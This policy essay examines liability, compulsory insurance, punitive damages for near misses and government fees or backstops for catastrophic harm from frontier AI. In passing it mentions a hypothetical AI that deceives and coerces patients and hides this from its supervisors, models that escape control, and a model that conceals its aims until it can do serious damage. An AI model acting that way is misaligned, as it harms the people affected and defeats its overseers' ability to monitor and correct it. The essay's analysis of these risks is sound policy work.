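An insurance mandate gives developers an incentive to reduce risk only if the law makes them liable for the harm they cause. Without that liability, a developer could hold a $2 billion policy on which nobody could ever claim. In comments on a draft California report, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, warned that premiums would stop tracking risk if courts did not make companies pay for that harm. This could happen because of gaps in existing law, new legal protections for developers, or a federal law that overrode state law.

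Trout's 2024 proposal therefore sets out new liability rules alongside compulsory insurance. They would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer's liability would be:

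- **Strict.** Victims would not have to prove carelessness. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.
- **Exclusive.** Only the developer would owe damages. After an attack on the power grid, a hospital could not also sue the software firm that had built an agent on the developer's model.
- **Limited.** The law would cap the total, at a level well above what the developer could be expected to pay.

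Exclusive liability puts all the claims under one policy, as with American reactors, so insurers could offer more cover on that policy. Compulsory cover would also keep the safest developers in the market, which would help hold premiums down. It would turn a huge but uncertain future cost into a definite annual bill. Trout considers this useful because executives who discount a possible disaster would still have to pay the premium, though the premium would reflect only losses up to the policy limit.

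In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that also makes liability strict. The bill applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not cap damages, and victims can still sue other companies under existing law.

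The bill summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) does not require developers to buy insurance or to prove that they can pay damages. The omission is surprising because the institute justifies the bill partly by the size of the losses, describing failures on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Unlimited liability would seriously threaten a developer with $223 billion, but a start-up with $100 million would have no more to lose than it does today.

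One provision partly makes up for this. Every frontier developer that contributed to a model would be liable for all of the damage, and could then try to recover a fair share from the others. If the start-up had modified a model that a richer developer had released, victims could collect everything from the richer one, which would give that developer a reason to care who builds on its work. But if the start-up had trained its own model from scratch, victims could collect only its $100 million.

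The bill would also complicate an insurance policy meant only for catastrophes. Its thresholds count harm from a developer's models over any 12 months, as well as harm from a single event. If a chatbot's medical advice caused 100 separate deaths in a year, these routine losses would together count as a catastrophe, and the developer would be strictly liable for them. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injuries, so claims could arrive long after the insurer had set its premium.

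### Insurers or certified auditors

Weil proposes compulsory insurance as a replacement for plans in which developers choose and pay licensed verifiers. An insurer could hire the same specialists a verifier would, or hire the verifier itself, but the insurer would lose money if the assessment was wrong. Weil bases the proposal on American car insurance, whose crash-testing institute also rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians are a good comparison for the victims of an AI-assisted attack because neither group chose the product that might hurt them.

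Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a different bargain in 2025. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. According to Weil, Ball compares this to the supervision of banks, and Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. The arrangement would appeal to developers because they would know in advance what the law required of them. A private body could update its standards faster than a legislature could.

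Weil objects that the legal protection encourages developers to do only what the certificate requires. Suppose a $5 million precaution would prevent $20 million of expected misuse each year, but the certifier's standard doesn't mention it. A developer that nobody can sue for that misuse would save nothing by taking the precaution. If the developer were strictly liable and insured, its insurer could save up to $20 million a year and would have good reason to insist on the precaution. Weil and Arnold add that it would be historically unusual to grant legal protection in exchange for measures as light as transparency and outside verification.

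But Weil's comparison leaves out an advantage of certification. A government can direct a certifier to require precautions against human extinction, while an insurer has no financial reason to require them. Weil wants public oversight of such risks to continue, and a verifier that cannot grant legal protection could usefully work alongside an insurer.

Weil also argues that a government could run an insurance mandate without expertise in AI, since it would only have to set minimum amounts of cover and check that insurers were financially sound. Regulators routinely check insurers' finances. Setting the minimum, which determines how much the insurer has at stake, is harder because a sensible figure depends on how much damage a model could do.

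### How the law sets amounts for tankers and rockets

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, most ships over 300 gross tons need a Certificate of Financial Responsibility from the Coast Guard to use American waters. To get one, the owner must show that they can pay for an oil spill up to a limit based on the ship's size and type. Under limits the Coast Guard set in 2023, a large double-hulled tanker requires $2,500 per gross ton, or $250 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The rate for a large single-hulled tanker is $4,000 per gross ton, so owners of the safer design can qualify with less money. Owners can use insurance, a guarantor or their own finances as proof.

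The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each rocket launch it licenses. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The company must carry insurance for that amount or show that it can pay. Federal law caps the requirement at $500 million for harm to the public and $100 million for damage to government property. It allows a lower amount if insurers worldwide will not sell that much coverage at a reasonable price.

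| | Oil tankers | Rocket launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of the amount | Size and hull type | Calculated loss for each launch |
| Current level | $2,500 per gross ton for large double-hulled tankers | Up to $500 million for harm to the public |
| Own assets allowed | Yes | Yes |
| What a company loses by failing to comply | Access to American waters | Permission to launch |

Neither formula would transfer easily to AI. A ship's tonnage roughly limits how much oil it can spill, but the computing power used to train a model does not limit the damage it can do. The FAA can work out where a rocket's debris might fall and how many people live there. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a model that might help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

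Even a perfect calculation of the maximum probable loss would not help much. The $500 billion accident in the worked example has a 0.1% chance each year, which is 10,000 times the FAA's cut-off for a single launch. The maximum probable loss would therefore be at least $500 billion, but a limit like the one for rockets would reduce the required cover to $500 million. Anthropic could satisfy either kind of law by showing the government that it has enough money in the bank.

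### Requiring too much or too little

If a law requires more cover than insurers will sell, it bans the activity. If it requires only what they will sell, it leaves the catastrophic tail almost untouched. With supply likely to run out at around $500 million, the choice for the $500 billion accident looks like this:

| Required cover | Who could supply it | Share of the loss | Insurers' yearly saving from halving the risk |
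| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Ordinary insurers | 0.02% | $50,000 |
| $500 million | Ordinary insurers, at their limit | 0.1% | $250,000 |
| $2 billion | Probably only a mutual or a forced pool | 0.4% | $1 million |
| $20 billion | Nobody at present | 4% | $10 million |
| $500 billion | Nobody | 100% | $250 million |

Trout would call the ban a "pyrrhic victory" and wants legislators to prevent it with a threat. If developers failed to form a mutual, regulators would order insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool whose members share a risk that the normal market will not cover. Trout expects this pool to do somewhat less than a mutual to prevent accidents and to charge much more, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual.

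The insurance industry could afford such a pool. Covering five developers for $2 billion each would put $10 billion at risk, about 0.8% of American insurers' $1.30 trillion surplus. A pool with no competitors could overcharge, and Trout suggests regulating its premiums. But lawmakers can reach only the third row of the table by making insurance compulsory.

Predictions that an insurance requirement will amount to a ban can turn out wrong. Before the oil certificates became compulsory for tankers at the end of 1994, the shipowners' clubs refused to act as guarantors because the law let victims sue a guarantor directly. Shipping companies warned that tankers would have to stop serving American ports. New specialist companies sold the guarantees instead, and tankers kept delivering oil. This gap was easier to fill than the one in AI, because the clubs already insured most of the underlying risk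 and objected mainly to the form of the guarantee.

Weil is less worried about a law that stops some development. If a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium, Weil writes, "that is the system working". That is reasonable when the premium is high because the developer is dangerous. But insurers might also refuse a careful developer, because experts disagree about the odds or because all five developers could fail together. The law would then stop that developer whether or not its work was worth the risk. People who think frontier development should stop might welcome that result, but an explicit ban would be easier to debate and enforce.

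The laws on rockets and reactors avoid accidentally banning these activities by requiring no more coverage than insurers will sell on reasonable terms. This gives insurers a lot of influence over how much coverage is required. If they decide that $300 million is all they can reasonably offer an AI developer, the requirement falls to $300 million. Weil accepts a limit of this kind and would base the mandate on what private capital can pay. To show how far losses can exceed that amount, Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 12 times the combined surplus of all its property and casualty insurers.

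### Objections to compulsory cover

The most serious political worry is that a mandate would become a substitute for regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, describes a growing trend on the technolibertarian right of calling for AI companies to be liable and then treating this as an argument against regulating them. Marcus wants liability too, but thinks it is pointless without suitable rules. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, goes further and calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their models, and a developer that expects to be sued may search less thoroughly.

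Trout replies that private and public oversight often support each other. Insurers can test a safety measure on their customers and then lobby for a law that applies it to everyone, as they did with airbags. The threat of regulation can also make companies take private rules more seriously. These are fair points, but private oversight can also be used to justify less public oversight. The NRC's chair recently cited the nuclear industry's safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. This danger is greater with AI because there is less regulation to begin with. A legislature that had passed a $2 billion insurance mandate might feel it had dealt with catastrophic risk, even though insurers would cover only 0.4% of the largest loss in the example.

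A mandate could also entrench the richest developers. A $2 billion policy might cost $160 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford but which is more than the $100 million start-up's total assets. Letting companies rely on their own assets would make this worse, because only the poorer ones would have to pay an insurer. Trout's proposed ban on captives would remove that advantage, and Trout also suggests requiring less cover from smaller developers. At the same rate, a $100 million requirement would cost the start-up $8 million a year. But a small company can train a dangerous model, and its insurer would then stand to lose only a twentieth as much. In the 2024 paper, Trout points out that frontier AI tends towards monopoly anyway because of its costs, so a mandate may not change the number of competitors much.

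Insurers might also use their influence to limit what developers owe. Trout offers three replies. First, lawyers for victims balance lawyers for insurers within the legal profession. Second, courts in many places award more when a defendant has insurance. Third, a study of the major changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had driven them. The second reply is weak here because a $2 billion policy would hardly make a company with $223 billion look richer to a court. The third concerns insurers with many kinds of customers, but developers would own the mutual that Trout prefers, so it would probably lobby for their interests.

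### What legislatures and developers have supported

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to prove they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for much wider legislation that would require operators of high-risk AI systems to accept strict liability and carry insurance. Its draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, so it was closer to Trout's shallow mandate than to the deep one. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and abandoned the directive in 2025.

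No legislature appears to have passed an insurance requirement for frontier developers by early December 2026. American lawmakers have shown more interest in verifiers. Weil reports that California's S.B. 813, which would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits, failed this session, while Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. In Connecticut's pilot, a certificate will help a company in court but not fully protect it.

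Members of both parties introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, and Weil thinks Congress could add compulsory insurance with an amendment. The verification and insurance duties would cover different events. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a frontier model and the loss of control over one, even if nobody is hurt. An insurer would pay for such an incident only if it led to damages.

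Liability itself has some support in Congress. Marcus quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who complained in September that AI executives wanted an antitrust exemption. Hawley proposed making them liable "for whatever bad stuff their bots do" instead.

Developers have said more about testing than about insurance. Weil notes that some AI companies already buy insurance for their agents voluntarily, and that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside each company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. None is a rule on liability or insurance.

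This is a change of emphasis for Anthropic. In 2024 it asked California legislators considering a safety bill to reduce pre-harm enforcement and focus on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes. Amodei now wants the law to apply much earlier, including by blocking the training or release of models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, a decision in which insurers played no part.

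## Charging for losses that no insurer will pay

The largest accident in the worked example causes $500 billion in losses, and under a $2 billion insurance mandate, premiums would not reflect $498 billion of that. Weil and Trout have each proposed making developers pay for this uninsured risk before a catastrophe. Weil would have courts add a charge for it to the damages for smaller accidents, and Trout would have the government collect the charge as a fee.

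### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts usually award compensatory damages, which pay for the harm a victim suffered. They sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed using punitive damages to charge developers for disasters so large that no court could collect the money afterwards. A developer would pay when a smaller accident showed that something much worse could have happened.

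Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. The same weakness has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million accident, which the developer can pay for. If a court can charge the developer only after the smaller accident, the award has to be 100 times the expected loss:

$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

The developer then expects to pay $100 million for the larger risk, plus compensation for the smaller accident. If it halves both the larger risk and the chance of the smaller accident, the award stays at $10 billion but becomes half as likely, which saves the developer $50 million. If it halves only the chance of the smaller accident, the award should double to $20 billion, and the developer saves nothing in punitive damages.

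In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes an AI system that deceives and coerces patients into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million. This calculation leaves out how likely the smaller accident was. If that accident had a 1% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay only $20 million for a $2 billion risk. Charging for the whole risk would require an award of $200 billion.

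Weil gives a fuller formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

award to one victim = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable loss, CP is the victim's own harm, and CT is the total expected harm from accidents the developer could pay for. In the first example, CT is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. The victims' combined harm is $50 million, which is 100 times CT, so together they receive 100 × N, or $10 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did. That would make CT $50 million, cut the award to $100 million and charge the developer for only a hundredth of the risk.

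The last part of the formula adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of the same measure across all the accidents the developer could pay for. A model's escape from a test would therefore lead to a much larger award than a billing error that did the same damage. Using the formula would require measuring the link between smaller and larger risks, which nobody has yet done reliably.

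### Obstacles in court

Victims would have to prove a danger that never materialised. Weil wants juries to use the risk estimate a reasonable developer would have made when training or releasing the model, without adjusting it because an accident later happened. Evaluators could list the ways the model might cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, whether the model was capable of it and how likely it was to do it. Experts on the two sides would probably disagree widely. In the first example, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would support an award of $100 billion, while one who put it at 1 in a million would support $100 million.

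Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan that juries do not need to be precise, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction (Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). But when awards can exceed a developer's wealth, even random errors can make it pay too little on average. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of all juries award nothing and half award $20 billion. The average award would be correct, but a developer with only $10 billion would pay an average of $5 billion.

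In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects such awards to vary so much that developers might find it safer to spend on lawyers than on precautions. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a good answer to critics who would leave the estimate to regulators, but it doesn't show that the jury's estimate is reliable.

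Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil writes that courts could not make an exception for AI alone, so legislation is the more likely route.

A statute could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. An award of $10 billion for a $50 million accident would be 200 times the compensatory damages. A limit of nine times would reduce the award to $450 million, and the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million for a $100 million risk. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007),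 the court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include most of those harmed by an AI catastrophe. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. A legislature could also argue that it was charging for a risk instead of punishing anyone, though judges might not accept that.

Developers also differ in their ability to pay. An award of $10 billion would take about 4.5% of Anthropic's roughly $223 billion in cash, but a start-up with $100 million could pay only 1% of the award. The award must be larger when near misses are rarer. If the smaller accident were as unlikely as the $1 trillion catastrophe, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Anthropic could pay in full only if the smaller accident were at least 4.5 times as likely as the catastrophe, and the start-up only if it were at least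 10,000 times as likely.

Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are unlikely. A model that hid its aims until it could do serious damage might never cause a smaller accident. A developer could also remove the warning signs without removing the danger, and Weil concedes that the threat of huge awards could encourage this. Even when a near miss is visible, the method works only if a victim sues. If Hugging Face accepted a private settlement from OpenAI for the break-in of July 2026, no jury would estimate what else the escaped model might have done.

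### A government fee for dangerous training runs

Weil doubts that governments could tax AI risk as they tax pollution, because they cannot easily measure how much danger each of a developer's actions adds. Trout proposes something close to such a tax. Every developer that trained a model above a set size would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would pay the damages if the model caused a covered disaster.

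A Pigouvian tax is economists' term for a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. If the annual chance of the $500 billion accident is 0.1%, the fee should be $500 million a year. Halving the chance would cut the developer's fee by $250 million and society's expected losses by the same amount. In the earlier example, another month of testing halved this chance but cost Anthropic $168 million in revenue, so the delay would be worthwhile if the fee reflected the extra testing.

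The government could also charge developers for the risk of extinction, even though it could never pay a claim for it, because a tax, unlike a premium, does not depend on expected claims. But the fee could be enormous. Filan notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would require a fee of $80 billion, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A one-in-a-billion chance would require $80 million. The larger fee would stop almost any developer and the smaller one hardly any, but nobody has evidence that could reliably distinguish between those odds.

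### Who would set the fee

Trout would have a government agency estimate the cost of each disaster and survey experts, including developers, on its probability. The experts would be paid for their answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for opinions that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

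Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The experts predict on average that 20% will answer yes, but 40% do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, it earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. This works only if they also expect most others to do the same.

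Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, because a lower estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and fining anyone who colludes. These rules would help with dishonesty, but if most experts sincerely underestimated the risk, the method would still reward them for giving low estimates.

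Trout's sample question also fails to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. It concerns how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and the proposed fee depends on that amount, adjusted for more efficient training methods. Both kinds of developer could therefore pay the same fee for models of the same size. Trout criticises the old government fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output and an owner could not reduce them by running the plant more safely. An AI fee would need questions about each developer's own safeguards, and experts would need access to the evidence.

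The government would spend some of the revenue on safety research, giving more to projects with wider support among developers. Trout recommends a formula called quadratic financing. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This would encourage developers to fund research that helps all of them. Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the funding formula need more testing. In the 2025 paper, Trout also suggests using prediction markets to set premiums, but these markets could not price extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet.

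### How the terrorism backstop works

The United States already insures some losses that private insurers will not carry alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and some businesses could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their bank loans. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says this halted major construction projects and grounded commercial flights. It puts the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and property damage made up only $56 billion. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002 to bring insurers back.

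Under current law, the programme pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the industry's losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year on the kinds of policy the programme covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, and the insurer pays the rest. The programme covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

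For example, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1 billion in losses would pay a $200 million deductible. The government would pay $640 million of the remaining $800 million, and the insurer would pay $160 million. The insurer would bear $360 million in total, which gives it some reason to care about its customers' security. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of its payments later through a surcharge on commercial policies.

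The federal terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the Senate voted unanimously on 28 September to extend the programme to 2034, and that no event has ever triggered it. The House had already passed its own extension by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*), but the two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). House leaders scheduled a vote on terrorism insurance for the week of 7 December (Newsroom America, 2026).

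The programme would be little help after many AI disasters. The law defines terrorism as an act by one or more people who are trying to coerce the public or the government. If terrorists used a model to attack a power grid, the attack could meet that definition, but a blackout caused by an escaped model acting by itself probably would not. The programme also has a limit of $100 billion, so even a certified attack that caused $500 billion in losses would exceed it by $400 billion.

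### The debate over a cyber backstop

A federal backstop for cyberattacks could cover some disasters that do not count as terrorism. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency assess whether one was needed. The Biden administration promised such an assessment in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have created one.

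Supporters of a backstop can point to scenarios with more than $1 trillion of economic damage, and opponents can answer that insurers can pay the much smaller part they have agreed to cover. A backstop that paid only for losses insurers already covered would mostly subsidise insurers. It would help victims more if insurers had to drop some of their exclusions for war and infrastructure failures in return, as the terrorism programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover.

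### Why expected rescue makes developers less careful

Governments may end up paying after a disaster even if they never promised to, because they cannot convincingly threaten to let an essential industry collapse or leave victims without help. Economists call the carelessness that comes from expecting such a rescue charity hazard. Trout thinks it could affect frontier AI because a catastrophe could be large enough to force an emergency response, and because politicians of both parties increasingly treat the industry as vital to security and the economy.

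The government could rescue a damaged company without bailing it out, by providing emergency services, compensating victims or giving the company generous loans and contracts. Trout finds that the companies responsible for BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico got little lasting charity but relied on the government's emergency response. Trout also points out that developers should expect less help if they think a disaster would lead to a regulatory backlash.

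The table shows how much a developer with $223 billion and a $2 billion policy would save each year by halving the 0.1% chance of the $500 billion accident. It counts only damages and government fees.

| Arrangement | Developer saves | Insurers save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability with no rescue | $112 million | $1 million |
| A 50% chance that the government pays the developer's share | $56 million | $1 million |
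| Free government cover above $2 billion | Nothing | $1 million |
| Government cover for the whole loss, with an accurate fee | $250 million | Nothing |

Free cover would therefore be worse for safety than an uncertain rescue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public bearing the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds little support among scholars for schemes funded entirely by the state, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits from it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy", and Trout cites evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful than similar programmes have in other rich countries.

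Trout still sees some advantage in an explicit government promise to pay. If the government will probably pay anyway, it may as well demand something in return first. The terrorism programme and the early nuclear programme both led companies to buy more private insurance, which reduced the public's share of the risk. But these advantages are reasons to charge for the promise and attach conditions to it, since free cover gives a developer less reason to be careful.

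### Safety conditions in return for cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government could require better security, more transparency and contributions towards the cost before agreeing to cover the largest AI losses. For example, it could refuse to cover a new model until inspectors had tested the developer's defences against theft. Unlike an insurer, it could also require precautions that reduce only the risk of extinction.

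The conditions a developer would accept depend on where the government's cover starts. If the government paid everything above $2 billion, it would save the developer in the table an expected $223 million a year, and the developer might agree to expensive precautions in return. But the developer would also lose its financial reason to prevent the accident, so the conditions would have to replace that incentive. If the government paid only after the developer had spent all its money, the developer would stay careful, but most of the benefit would go to victims. The developer would gain almost nothing from the cover and could refuse the conditions.

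Making participation compulsory, as Trout proposes, avoids this bargaining problem. The government could then stop a training run if the developer had not met the conditions or paid the fee. Conditions enforced this way work like a licence, and the government could impose them without selling cover. The cover would still help victims, provided the government did not cancel it when a developer broke the rules. The government could instead pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

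### What private insurers would still do

Weil's proposal could give insurers more reason to prevent near misses, but only where they can pay punitive damages. Without them, halving the 1% chance of the $50 million accident saves an insurer $250,000 in expected claims. If a $2 billion policy also covered the $10 billion award, the insurer would owe its full limit, and the same precaution would save it $10 million. But California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not let insurers pay punitive damages for a company's own misconduct, and neither does New York. A legislature that adopted Weil's plan could also allow insurers to cover these awards, though insurers might respond by excluding them from their policies.

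Even then, the insurer would gain from preventing the accident that triggers the award, whether or not doing so made the catastrophe less likely. It would also gain from keeping damaging evidence out of court. Weil would also require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, so that an underwriter would be involved before any accident. Courts would still estimate the larger risk, and the policy limit would still cap the insurer's financial stake in it.

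Trout's fee would bypass insurers. Trout prefers direct government cover to reinsurance because the government could then influence developers without an intermediary. A layered backstop, such as the one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, would keep insurers in the first layer. If insurers responded by raising their limit from $500 million to $2 billion, halving the chance of the largest accident would save them $1 million a year instead of $250,000. They would have far more to lose if they also had to pay 20% of losses above $2 billion, as in the terrorism programme. But they would then owe almost $100 billion more for the largest accident, five times the most Trout thinks any company can insure.

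*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the government share with insurers summary results from classified tests of whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Private evaluators cannot run those tests, and the results would help underwriters decide whom to insure and what to charge. In return, insurers' engineers could inspect developers on the government's behalf.
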